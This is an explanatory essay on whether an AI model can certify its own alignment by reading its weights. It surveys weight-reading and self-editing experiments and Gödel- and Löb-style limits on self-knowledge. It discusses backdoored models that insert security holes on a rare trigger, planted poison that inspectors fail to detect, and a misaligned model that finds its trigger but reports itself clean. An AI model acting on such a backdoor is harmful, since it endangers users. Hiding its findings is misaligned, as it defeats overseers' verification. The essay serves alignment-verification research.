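# Whether an AI system could certify its own alignment by inspecting its own weights

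## What it would mean for a model to certify its own alignment

An AI system would certify its own alignment if it examined its own internals, concluded that it reliably pursues the goals its developers or users intend, and reported this in a way that gave other people reason to accept it. Logicians considered a version of this idea long before there were systems to test it on. In June 1972, at a meeting devoted to the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked whether there is "anything paradoxical in the idea of a machine that knows its own program completely". *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability* (Horsten, 2005) quotes the question from the philosopher Hao Wang. The question is now a practical one for neural networks, because a network's program is largely a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can give it to the network as input.

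### Weights, activations and alignment

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it does so. Training adjusts them little by little until the outputs score well, and after that they normally stay fixed. The activations are the temporary numbers the network computes while processing an input, so they differ from one input to the next.

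A network's weights and architecture (the plan of what gets multiplied and added in what order) together fully specify its behaviour on every input, as Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. But language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the weights fix only the probabilities of the words. People also rarely use a model on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which adds components such as user interfaces and content filters. A verdict based on the weights alone covers the model, but gives little information about what the rest of the product does.

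The people who trained a model don't know what it will do, even if its weights fix its behaviour. They choose how it learns and then find out, incompletely, what it has learned. Interpretability is the attempt to close this gap in their knowledge by working out what a network's weights or activations compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow.

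An aligned system reliably pursues the goals its developers or users intend, including in situations it never saw in training. Tests cannot establish that a model will do so in new situations, because two models can give identical answers on every test while one pursues the intended goal and the other pursues something that merely coincided with it during training. The weights of the two models do differ, which is the reason to inspect them.

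### Why access to one's own program is no paradox

It can seem that no program could contain a complete copy of itself, since the copy would need to contain a copy, and so on without end. There is a way round this, and it works in English as well as in code. Consider this instruction:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

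Anyone who follows the instruction will write out all of it, including the quotation marks. The instruction has two parts, an order and a quoted description of that order, and applying the order to the description reproduces both. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds the same construction in programs that print their own source code and in von Neumann's design for a machine that builds copies of itself.

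The general result is Kleene's recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. It says that for anything that can be computed from a program's text, there is a program that computes it from its own text. A programmer may therefore write "take my own text and do the following with it" and be sure that such a program exists. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) gives the example of a program that prints 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that simulates its own run for a limited number of steps. Without the limit, the simulation might never finish, and the version of the theorem they use covers only procedures that always finish. Such a program can find out what it does within the limit on the run it simulates, but this leaves open what it would do on all other inputs.

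A language model doesn't need the trick, because its developers can save the weights to a file and let the model read the file as text or analyse it with software. Outsiders can do the same with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes how researchers at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, the raw weights of some small networks, though none of those networks was Astra. Reading the file doesn't make it out of date, because reading changes the model's activations but not its weights. Size is an obstacle, since large models have hundreds of billions of weights, far more than they can take in at once. But a model can work through the file in parts, or write programs that do so.

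As far as possession goes, the answer to Gödel's question is no, but knowing may require more than possession. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) constructed an idealised reasoner that knows its own code. The trade-off is that it does not know its own factivity, that is, that whatever it knows is true.

### A model with one rare trigger

Suppose a company has trained a coding assistant that does what its users want unless the input contains one rare string of characters. When it sees that string, it inserts a security vulnerability into the code it writes. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the string is its trigger. Nobody at the company suspects that the trigger exists. The company gives the assistant its own weights and a set of interpretability tools, and asks it whether it is aligned.

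A model that fails its users whenever a particular trigger string appears is not aligned, but ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this. If one input in a billion contains the trigger, a million random tests have about a one in a thousand chance of hitting it, and a 95 per cent chance would require about three billion tests. The weights are a more promising place to look, because they contain whatever makes the trigger work, even if nobody ever types the string.

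In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) built small language models with this structure, which produce gibberish whenever they meet the keyword "SUDO" in angle brackets. Producing gibberish on cue is hardly a goal, so one might reasonably call such a model faulty rather than misaligned in any deeper sense. The security hole is closer to what people fear, but the two pose much the same problem for an inspector, because both models look fine until their input contains the right string.

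While the assistant inspects its own weights, the trigger is normally absent from its input, so it behaves well, as usual. But if it works out the trigger string and writes it in its notes, the string becomes part of its input and may set off the behaviour it is investigating.

### Who inspects, who reports and who relies

Certification involves four roles: a system under inspection, an inspector that reaches a verdict, a reporter that passes the verdict on, and a party who relies on the report. When an outside accountant audits a company, the accountant both inspects and reports, and investors rely on the report. In self-certification, a single model fills the first three roles. Only the relying party is separate, perhaps a regulator or a developer deciding whether to release the model.

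It is useful to distinguish the inspector from the reporter even when one model is both, because a false report can come about in two ways. The assistant may have missed its trigger, or it may have found the trigger and left it out. The company relying on the report sees the same reassurance in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. Better interpretability tools would help with the first problem but might do nothing about the second.

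To certify its own alignment, a model would have to do three things that people often conflate: have access to its weights, understand what they compute, and give someone else reason to believe its verdict.

Having the weights is easy, as we have seen with the file, but understanding them is harder. Here, understanding them means that the assistant can work out which inputs trigger the bad behaviour and what that behaviour is. Astra had the full weights of Goworek and colleagues' models in plain text and could often pick out the poisoned one of a pair, but it did not find the trigger in any run.

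Even if the assistant understood itself perfectly, the company would have only its word for this. A misaligned assistant might report that it had found no hidden behaviour, just as an aligned one would. The company needs either a reason to think that a misaligned assistant would have written a different report, or a way to check the work without trusting the assistant. Neither necessarily requires the company to understand the weights. Someone can check a long proof line by line and have excellent grounds for its conclusion without much insight into why it is true.

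### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a statement that a system is aligned, backed by a procedure that gives others reason to rely on the statement. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a stricter standard and requires a guarantee. An example of a guarantee is a proof that a sorting program puts every admissible list in order. The proof gives programmers a better reason to trust the program than the fact that it has already sorted many lists.

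Agarwal's definitions make the requirement exact. Let θ stand for a system's weights, let A\*(θ) be its alignment score on a scale from 0 to 1, and let δ be a small tolerance. A verifier V examines the system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". The verifier is sound if

V(θ) = aligned implies A\*(θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

which means that, up to the tolerance, it never certifies a misaligned system. It is complete if the implication also runs the other way,

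A\*(θ) ≥ 1 − δ implies V(θ) = aligned,

which means that it certifies every aligned system. Either property is cheap on its own. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, and a verifier that accepts everything is complete. For safety, soundness matters more: a sound but incomplete verifier will hold back some good systems, whereas an unsound one will wave through some bad ones.

Soundness is a property of a verifier across all the systems it might inspect, so a single correct verdict does not establish it. A model that always answers "aligned" when asked will be right if it happens to be aligned, but that answer does not certify its alignment. Soundness is harder to achieve in self-certification because each model acts as its own verifier, so V is no longer one fixed procedure. Self-certification is sound only if every misaligned model that inspects itself would give itself a failing verdict.

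A certificate's value also depends on whether it rests on proof or on evidence. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) adopts the convention that a system has a safety property only if it behaves safely on every input. By this standard, the coding assistant fails because of a single string, even if it passes a billion other tests. Those passed tests are still evidence, and sometimes strong evidence. Engineers certify aircraft controls and medical devices by measurement, as Agarwal notes, but they start from a defined target and a justified threshold for error. Nobody has written down a function that scores alignment. Agarwal doubts that anyone will, since what counts as aligned depends on human values that are hard to formalize completely, and assumes A\* only for the sake of argument.

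This difficulty affects broad claims far more than narrow ones. Take the claim that the assistant never outputs a certain password on a given list of ten thousand inputs. If the model's outputs involve no randomness, the company can prove or disprove the claim by running all ten thousand. The claim that the assistant has good goals covers inputs that nobody has listed, and it depends on a word that nobody has defined. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues for pessimism but still makes this distinction, holding that computational limits count against a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use but do not make every restricted property hard to verify. It is easy to read too much into a narrow certificate, since the one about the password could be entirely correct while the trigger remained in the model.

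A semantic property of a program concerns what the program does on its inputs, not how it is written. This distinction affects what an inspector could learn from the weights. Gumbau Mezquita's example of a non-semantic property is "has at most 100 states", which can be checked by counting. Safety is semantic. Agarwal requires alignment to be semantic too, but elsewhere assumes that two networks with the same outputs on every possible input could differ in alignment, which is inconsistent. The semantic reading seems better for certification, because a network that does the right thing on every possible input cannot go wrong. The risk comes from networks that agree on the inputs someone has tried but differ on others.

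### The rival views

Optimists think a model with access to its own weights, good tools and enough skill at interpretability could discover what goals it has and show its work well enough for others to accept the result. One objection from logic is that a machine cannot know both its exact program and that its own reasoning is truthful. Gumbau Mezquita argues on computational grounds that no algorithm can certify every sufficiently general system, and that having a second AI supervise the first only moves the problem to the supervisor. Others worry less about what a model could discover than about whether a misaligned one would report it honestly. Agarwal argues that no efficient procedure can give a sound and complete guarantee over all inputs, but that probabilistic assurance, or assurance over a bounded set of inputs, is still possible.

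## Why some expect a model could vouch for itself

Optimists about self-certification point out that whatever makes the coding assistant's trigger work is already in its weights, so finding it takes only skill and labour. AI models are acquiring the skill and can supply the labour cheaply.

### The argument from full access

Since the weights and architecture determine what a model does on every input, Atkinson asked why researchers don't "simply learn a function from weights to interpretation". Researchers would train a second network to take the first one's weights as input and predict some property of it. As of late 2024, much of this work tried to predict modest properties, such as a network's test score or the settings used to train it.

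Full access also permits experiments that no psychologist could run on a person. A model with a copy of its own weights can change one matrix in the copy, give the original and the altered version the same question with the same random seed, and compare the answers. To test whether part of the network causes a behaviour, it can weaken that part and see whether the behaviour weakens too. It can repeat this on any input.

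Another reason is that interpretability tools already produce more material than people can read. Goworek and colleagues mention one tool that produces more text about a model's inner workings than the model outputs, and another that finds millions of features, patterns in the activations that seem to stand for particular concepts. Going through them is repetitive work, and they argue that AI agents could do it even if they were no better at it than a human researcher.

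In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) proposed "auditing without evaluation", in which agents would find "hidden problems or capabilities" without running the model. A similar hope appears in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. The method is to train a model briefly towards some trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), train it separately towards the opposite, and subtract one change in the weights from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible weights that represents the trait. There is preliminary evidence that such directions can reveal a worrying trait as it emerges in training, before anyone has found an input that makes the model misbehave.

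None of this requires the inspector to be the model itself, since anyone with the weights has the same access. The advantage of self-inspection is that the inspector is always available and exactly as capable as the system it inspects. Human inspectors may fall further behind as models grow, and a developer who wants to inspect the strongest model has no stronger one to use.

### Reading a network from its numbers

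Takehi and colleagues at MIT published their results on 2 November 2026. In the simplest experiment, they gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network, with no tools, and asked which game the network had learned to play. Astra correctly answered Breakout, with 99 per cent confidence. It correctly identified the game for all four networks of this kind, and the shape for three small networks that each draw one shape.

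*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) replied the next day. Each input to the game networks corresponds to one cell of the game board and one kind of object, and the prompt labelled the kinds, such as "agent" and "moving objects". The weights leaving an input are large if the network relies on that kind of object in that cell. Three lines of Python turn these weights into a heat map, on which Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom and Pac-Man's maze is recognizable. Goedecke thinks a smart human researcher could have done this and everything else in the post.

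A model that inspects weights as well as a competent researcher, but never tires and can run as a thousand copies, would be a good inspector, so it matters little for certification whether a human could do the same work. A bigger worry is that the numbers deep inside a network aren't labeled with what they represent.

To test how much Astra could recover beyond the labelled layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on games of their own. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in every run, but it reported that the player collected moles by stepping on them. In another game, it located everything but missed that the target was shooting at the player. An audit has to identify which actions do damage, so recovering the layout alone would not be enough.

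Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, ran a harder test on a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. The networks were image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, and the prompts gave no class names. Opus recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and found that its outputs fell into two groups, which were vehicles and animals. Ahmed then shuffled the order of the outputs. Opus still found the two groups in their new positions, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. Most of these results come from single runs, but in each error the model did the local arithmetic correctly and filled in the meaning from what it had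 learned about famous datasets. The risk would be at least as great in self-inspection, because a language model's training includes a great deal of text about what AI assistants are supposed to be like, and it could easily supply that as the meaning of its own weights.

The most encouraging result for the optimists comes from Goworek and colleagues, who used a network that plays Breakout. A model called Astra had written the network's weights directly, number by number, without any training. Astra and another model, Opus 5.5, then independently translated the weights back into ordinary Python code without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tried. If a model could do this to itself, people could read the resulting program and decide whether they liked it. But Astra's network was a program to begin with. Only 815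 of its 20,486 weights were not zero, and its units behaved like on/off switches. Training, by contrast, leaves nearly every weight with some small value and spreads each function over many weights.

### How Astra found the looping fault

Takehi and colleagues' best-known result is about Qwen3.5-0.8B, a real language model with about 800 million weights. When given a mathematics problem, it tends to keep checking its work, with phrases like "wait, let me verify", until it reaches its limit on tokens (words or pieces of words). On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, 93.0 per cent of its runs hit the 32,000-token limit. Qwen's own documentation includes a warning about such loops.

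Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics without any training. Astra could write Python code and run the small model, so it did not work from the weights alone. Honnibal (2026) complained in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that this experiment used quite different methods from the ones that worked from raw weights. According to Goedecke, Astra wrote four pairs of texts, each with one text that looped and one that did not. It then measured which weights contributed most to the difference in the network's activations between the two texts, and tried reducing those weights until the loops became rarer.

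The edit that worked changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. Astra had found a "direction" associated with looping, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the long list of numbers that makes up a layer's activations. According to TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, a web page where visitors can run the original and edited models side by side, Astra subtracted that direction from the output weights of 64 neurons in layers 15 and 19. The share of runs that hit the token limit fell from 93.0 to 33.1 per cent, and the score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

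The edited model had not learned any mathematics. Goedecke points out that the original model already solved the problems it finished, and says a competent researcher would have tried Astra's method. Goworek and colleagues add that the gain shrinks sharply under different sampling settings. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of the eight experiments rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers. Still, Astra traced a fault in a working language model to a few neurons and mostly fixed it by changing them.

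A less famous result in the same post is more relevant to alignment. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra two language models and asked it which one was sycophantic. Ahmed reports that Astra could not tell from the weights alone, but could once it was allowed to look at the models' attention patterns, which show what earlier text a model draws on as it processes each new word. Sycophancy is the closest thing to a bad goal in these experiments. The result considerably weakens the argument from full access, because attention patterns, unlike weights, exist only when a model is run on inputs that somebody has chosen.

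### A model that edited its own weights

In Takehi and colleagues' experiments, a strong model worked on much weaker ones. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) came closer to self-inspection in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and to its graded answers on practice math problems. It could write code to read and change the weights, and could request up to 20 runs of itself, either to answer practice problems or to record its activations. The researchers blocked every form of training. The model's edits applied to a copy, so the model making them stayed the same throughout.

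One session went as follows.

1. The model read its results. It had run out of tokens on 80.5 per cent of the practice problems, but 96 per cent of the answers it finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it was failing to stop.
2. It recorded its activations on finished and unfinished answers and compared them. The two differed most in the late layers, so it began at layer 56 of 64 and weakened the direction that separated them.
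3. It tested the edit by answering the same problems with and without it. The edits to late layers made things worse. In one test, the edited copy gained one correct answer and lost six.
4. After eight of its 20 runs it had nothing to show for them. It guessed that the trouble might start earlier in the network, looked at the earlier layers, and moved to layer 8.
5. It computed a new direction from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and removed 5 per cent of it from the two matrices through which layer 8 writes its output.
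6. It tested this edit three times. The edited copy gained 4 answers and lost 2, then gained 6 and lost 5, then gained 14 and lost 4. The model submitted the edit.

The change in step 5 has a simple form. If W is one of the two matrices and u is the direction, scaled to length one, then the new matrix is

W − 0.05 u uᵀW.

The term u uᵀW is the part of the matrix's output that points along u, so the formula shrinks that part by a twentieth and leaves the rest unchanged.

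This looks very much like what a careful researcher would do, including the morning spent on the wrong layers. But accuracy rose only slightly, from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent, on 490 problems that the model had never seen, with eight answers to each.

Fan and colleagues' headline gain of 6.6 points, from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on the same problems, comes from a later series of eight sessions. In these, the software tested each finished edit on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it. The model withdrew in five sessions, twice because the reserved problems showed almost no benefit. The three edits it submitted gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, and the smallest gain could be chance. To its credit, the model gave up its own work when the evidence went against it, as an honest inspector must be able to do. However, the most successful edit was also the least like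 a diagnosis, because it was closer to adjusting a setting and finding that results improve than to understanding a mechanism. The model raised a single setting by the same amount in all 48 layers of one type, which by its own account makes those layers forget faster, so that long reasoning gets stuck less.

The smaller models in the same family did badly. The 2-billion-weight model never ran itself. Nine in ten of its attempts at code failed, and it once described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model tested its edits 17 times, and each time the edited copy solved nothing while the original solved 40 to 50 per cent of the problems. It kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any harm. It submitted an edit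 that cut its score from 47.5 per cent to zero.

Fan and colleagues infer that the ability emerges with scale. That is plausible, and it is the result that should most encourage optimists, because it suggests that even larger models will be better at inspecting themselves. But the evidence comes from one family of models, mostly with one session per size and task. The 9-billion-weight model, which failed, had the same access and tools as the largest model but lacked the judgement to design a test that could have shown it was wrong.

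### The damaged copy

Fan and colleagues also gave the models a task with a known answer. They copied each model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with random noise. In the largest model, the noise was 200 times as large as the typical variation among the weights there, and the copy could no longer solve any of 200 unseen mathematics problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt and asked it to find and repair them.

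The 27-billion-weight model first attributed the damage to the earliest layers, tried some edits there and dropped them. It then compared the largest weight with the median in each of the layers' output matrices. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix, in layer 30, and at most 163 times the median in the others. After the model capped the extreme values at 15 times the median, accuracy rose from zero to 33.0 per cent on the unseen problems, and from 7 to 70 per cent on six sets of image problems that had played no part in the session. The undamaged model scored 58.5 and 84 per cent respectively.

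The repair was impressive but imprecise. The model decided that the damage was widespread, so it capped the faulty matrix in layer 30 and applied the same cap to 19 others that had nothing wrong with them. When the researchers later capped only the matrix in layer 30, the copy solved 55.0 per cent of the problems. The unnecessary caps had lowered the score by 22 points, and the model had not discovered this. It could identify a fault but could not tell that the other matrices were sound, which it would need to do to certify itself.

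The undamaged model also did all the thinking. The damaged copy could hardly have run the session, since it garbled the numbers in simple problems. In self-certification, the model being inspected is also the inspector, so it has to do the inspection with whatever faults it has.

Smaller models left their damaged copies at zero. The 9-billion-weight model once printed the spread of values in a series of matrices, and the damaged one's spread was about eight times that of any other, but the model did not mention it.

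### How far the study of large models has come

A model with hundreds of billions of weights is more than ten million times larger than a small network that plays Breakout. For models of that size, the leading laboratories have recently moved away from the kind of understanding that a certificate would seem to need.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,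 moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly and measure.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems, and real incidents of misbehaviour need investigating now. The people best placed to produce a complete account of a large model are therefore spending more of their time on other work, though neither reason suggests that full understanding is impossible.

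Current tools can read parts of a model's thinking as it happens. Anthropic's Jacobian lens identifies the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers while it processes a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters and largely discards the ones that give poor readings. It more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Other methods, such as natural language autoencoders and introspection adapters, produce descriptions in words. An investigator can learn a lot from a lens like Anthropic's about what a model was thinking when it broke a rule. But the lens reads activations, so the investigator needs an occasion on which the model broke the rule, and the coding assistant has not yet done so.

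### From repairing a fault to certifying that there is none

Fan and colleagues say that a session like theirs needs only "a check of success". In their experiments the check is a function g(x, y), which equals 1 if y is the right answer to problem x and 0 otherwise. The model's accuracy is the average of g over many problems, and every edit is meant to raise it. For mathematics the function is easy to supply because the answers are known.

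Nobody has such a function for goals. Developers can grade particular behaviours, and a company could check the assistant's code for security holes. But an assistant that misbehaves only on a rare string would get full marks on the practice problems, leaving the method no bad answers to compare with the good ones. Astra found the looping direction by comparing texts that looped with texts that did not, and Qwen3.5-27B compared its finished answers with its unfinished ones. A trigger that appears in one input in a billion lowers average accuracy by at most a ten-millionth of a percentage point, whereas the margin of error on Fan and colleagues' best result was about 1.5 percentage points either way.

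The model found the damaged matrix from its weights alone by looking for an outlier, which an optimist can cite in reply, but that fault was extremely large. Fan and colleagues had first tried noise at 20 and 60 times the normal variation, and accuracy barely changed. The model also had the information that a fault existed. Hidden behaviour that a network acquires in training changes the weights less noticeably. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra pairs of adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) as well as the pairs of language models mentioned earlier, and counted how often it picked the bad one.

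| What the researchers planted | Astra's correct picks |
|---|---|
| Poison mixed in throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Poison added by later training | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that makes the model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of effort |

Guessing would get half of these right, so Astra could not detect the backdoored adapters. Its perfect score on the first row is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the very rare tokens it identified as the trigger, which showed signs of training only in the poisoned model, were probably traces of the gibberish that the trigger produces. Astra might do better with code and the ability to run the models, but a capable attacker might also hide a backdoor better. Cryptographers have built backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect.

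Optimists can still make progress by planting faults, even with no independent way to check what a model's goals are. Researchers can hide many kinds of bad behaviour in copies of a model, count how often the inspector finds them, and use that rate to judge how much a clean report is worth. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that the inspector catches 70 per cent of such faults and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance of a fault falls to about 3 per cent. This is useful evidence but far from a guarantee, and the 70 per cent applies only if faults that arise by accident resemble the ones researchers think of planting.

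The inspector would also need to know when to stop looking, because a search that finds no fault may mean either that the model is sound or that the inspector was not good enough. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested a similar ability by including impossible edits among the 42 tasks it set for leading models. The models could read small networks and write working ones, but they could not tell an impossible edit from a hard one. Fan and colleagues are enthusiastic about models that upgrade themselves for life, but they want people to evaluate every self-edited model for safety and confirm it before it is used.

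## What Gödel's theorems imply for a machine that knows its own program

Better models may overcome the failures in these experiments, but the objection from logic would still apply, because it holds even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited time that never makes a mistake. If such a reasoner knows exactly which program it is, it cannot also know that everything it concludes is true.

### A machine that cannot tell which one it is

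A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In his first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, Gödel showed that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic proves every truth of arithmetic. He constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". If the system is consistent, the sentence is true but the system cannot prove it. The same limit applies to a computer program that prints theorems one after another, because such a program is equivalent to a formal system.

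Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines. He claimed that every consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot prove but a person can see to be true.

But a person can see this only if she knows that the machine is consistent, and she can write the sentence down only if she knows the machine's program. If she is the machine, she may know neither. Benacerraf (2003) concluded in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, that Lucas might well be a machine, but one whose program is so complex that he cannot find out which machine he is. Gödel had said something similar in a 1951 lecture. *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge* (Fano and Graziani, 2011) quotes his remark that if the mind is a finite machine, it is one "unable to understand completely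 its own functioning".

In his rejoinder, *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003) complained that an opponent who calls him a machine but will not name the machine has told him nothing. He also thought the position contradictory, since he could refute each particular machine as soon as someone named it. But to refute a machine this way, he has to know that it is consistent, and he admitted that there is no general method for finding that out. He proposed to get the premise from his opponent, who must believe that the machine is consistent if he believes it is equivalent to Lucas. That concession might win Lucas the debate, but it does not prove that the machine is consistent.

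Benacerraf argued that if a person is a machine, they can't know which one. That is plausible for people, who have never seen their own programs, but not for the coding assistant, because the company has given it the file that contains its program.

### The contradiction, line by line

The logician William Reinhardt showed in 1986 that a machine runs into a contradiction if it knows both its own program and its own truthfulness. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2018) gives a short version of the proof. The machine in the proof knows the standard axioms for the whole numbers (Peano arithmetic) and every truth of elementary logic, and it draws the conclusions that follow. Everything it knows is true, a property called factivity.

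Write K(p) for "the machine knows p", and let e be the program that prints everything the machine knows. Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences, a close relative of the self-printing instruction, supplies a sentence g for which arithmetic proves

g ↔ program e never prints g.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. The machine's knowledge is the output of e, so K(g) ↔ program e prints g.
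2. Putting this together with the definition of g gives K(g) ↔ not g. If the machine knew g, g would be false.
3. Whatever the machine knows is true, so K(g) → g.
4. Suppose that g is false. Then the machine knows g, by line 2, and so g is true, by line 3. Hence g cannot be false. It is true, and the machine does not know it.
5. The machine can go through lines 1 to 4 for itself. It knows arithmetic, it knows that its program is e, and **it knows that whatever it knows is true**. So it concludes g, and now K(g).
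6. By line 2, g is false, which contradicts line 4.

Line 3 requires only that the machine be truthful. Only line 5 requires the machine to know that it is truthful, because the machine must use line 3 as a premise in its own reasoning there. Without that knowledge, the argument stops at line 4, where the machine has missed a truth but there is no contradiction.

An outsider who knows the program and trusts the machine can also reach line 4, and so learns g. Lucas's argument is right to this extent, but the outsider's advantage comes from a premise that the machine must do without, not from a superior kind of mind.

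### Two truthful machines

A truthful machine can therefore have either piece of self-knowledge, but not both. Separate proofs show that each kind of machine exists.

The logician Timothy Carlson proved in 2000, confirming a conjecture of Reinhardt's, that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and also know that it is some program. It just can't know which. The difference lies in the order of two phrases:

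K(there is a program e that prints exactly what I know)

is possible for this machine, whereas

there is a program e such that K(e prints exactly what I know)

is not. Someone can know in the same way that one of the tickets in a raffle has won without knowing of any ticket that it is the winner. Carlson's result also disposes of Lucas's charge of contradiction, since it shows that a reasoner can hold Benacerraf's position consistently.

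Alexander's machine, which knows its own code, is the opposite case. Alexander starts with a list of axioms that includes arithmetic, some basic principles of knowledge and the statement "I know exactly what program n prints", with n left blank. For any n, some program prints all the consequences of the completed list. By Kleene's recursion theorem, n can be chosen so that program n itself prints exactly the consequences of the list that names n. The statement about the machine's code is then true, and so are the other axioms, so everything the machine infers from them is true. But "whatever I know is true" is not on the machine's list, and if Alexander had added it, line 5 would have followed.

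An earlier paper, *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (Alexander, 2012), treats this as a general remedy for paradoxes of knowledge. It separates the axioms that a reasoner fully trusts from those that are true but that the reasoner may not know, and puts truthfulness in the second group. Alexander illustrates the distinction with the four-colour theorem, which he accepts on the authority of the people who proved it, though he is confident that he will never discover a proof himself.

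A model that can read its own weights is in the same position as Alexander's machine, which cannot establish that it is truthful. Alexander proves that the machine is truthful, and readers can follow the proof.

If the company didn't tell the assistant whose weights it was reading, the assistant would still be unable to prove that the reasoning in them is sound. Benacerraf's argument shows that a reasoner who meets a program at least as powerful as himself cannot prove both that the program includes basic arithmetic and that he could prove everything it proves, whether or not he recognises the program as his own.

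### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

Mathematicians usually state the limit in terms of proof instead of knowledge. Let S be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and write Prov(P) for the arithmetical statement that S proves P. One would hope that S could establish

Prov(P) → P

for every statement P, that is, "if I prove P, then P". It seems a modest thing to ask of a system that it vouch for its own proofs. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is that S can prove "if I prove P, then P" only for statements P that it already proves.

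The proof needs three facts about Prov, which Fano and Graziani list. If S proves something, then S can prove that it does. S can prove that its proofs obey the rule "from A and 'if A then B', infer B". And S can prove the first of these facts about itself. It also needs a self-referential sentence L, for which S proves

L ↔ (Prov(L) → P).

Now suppose that S proves Prov(P) → P.

1. S can reason: "If I prove L, then I also prove 'Prov(L) → P', because L is equivalent to it."
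2. S can add: "If I prove L, then I also prove Prov(L). Putting the two together, I prove P." So S has proved Prov(L) → Prov(P).
3. By assumption S proves Prov(P) → P, so it proves Prov(L) → P.
4. But Prov(L) → P is equivalent to L, so S has now proved L.
5. Since S has proved L, it can prove Prov(L), and line 3 gives P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. He proved it long before Löb's theorem, but it follows from Löb's theorem in a few lines. To say that S is consistent is to say that S does not prove 0 = 1. Since S can prove that 0 = 1 is false, "I do not prove 0 = 1" is equivalent in S to

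Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.

If S proved its own consistency, it would also prove "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, S would then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

For the coding assistant, let P be the claim "I never insert a vulnerability". By Löb's theorem, the assistant can prove that a proof of P would be trustworthy only if it can also prove P. It therefore can't establish the trustworthiness of such a proof as a separate first step before looking for one.

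The developers also cannot simply build in S's trust in its own proofs. If they add the axiom "if I prove P, then P" for every statement P, where "I" means S with the new axioms included, then by Löb's theorem the extended system proves every statement, including both that the assistant is safe and that it is not.

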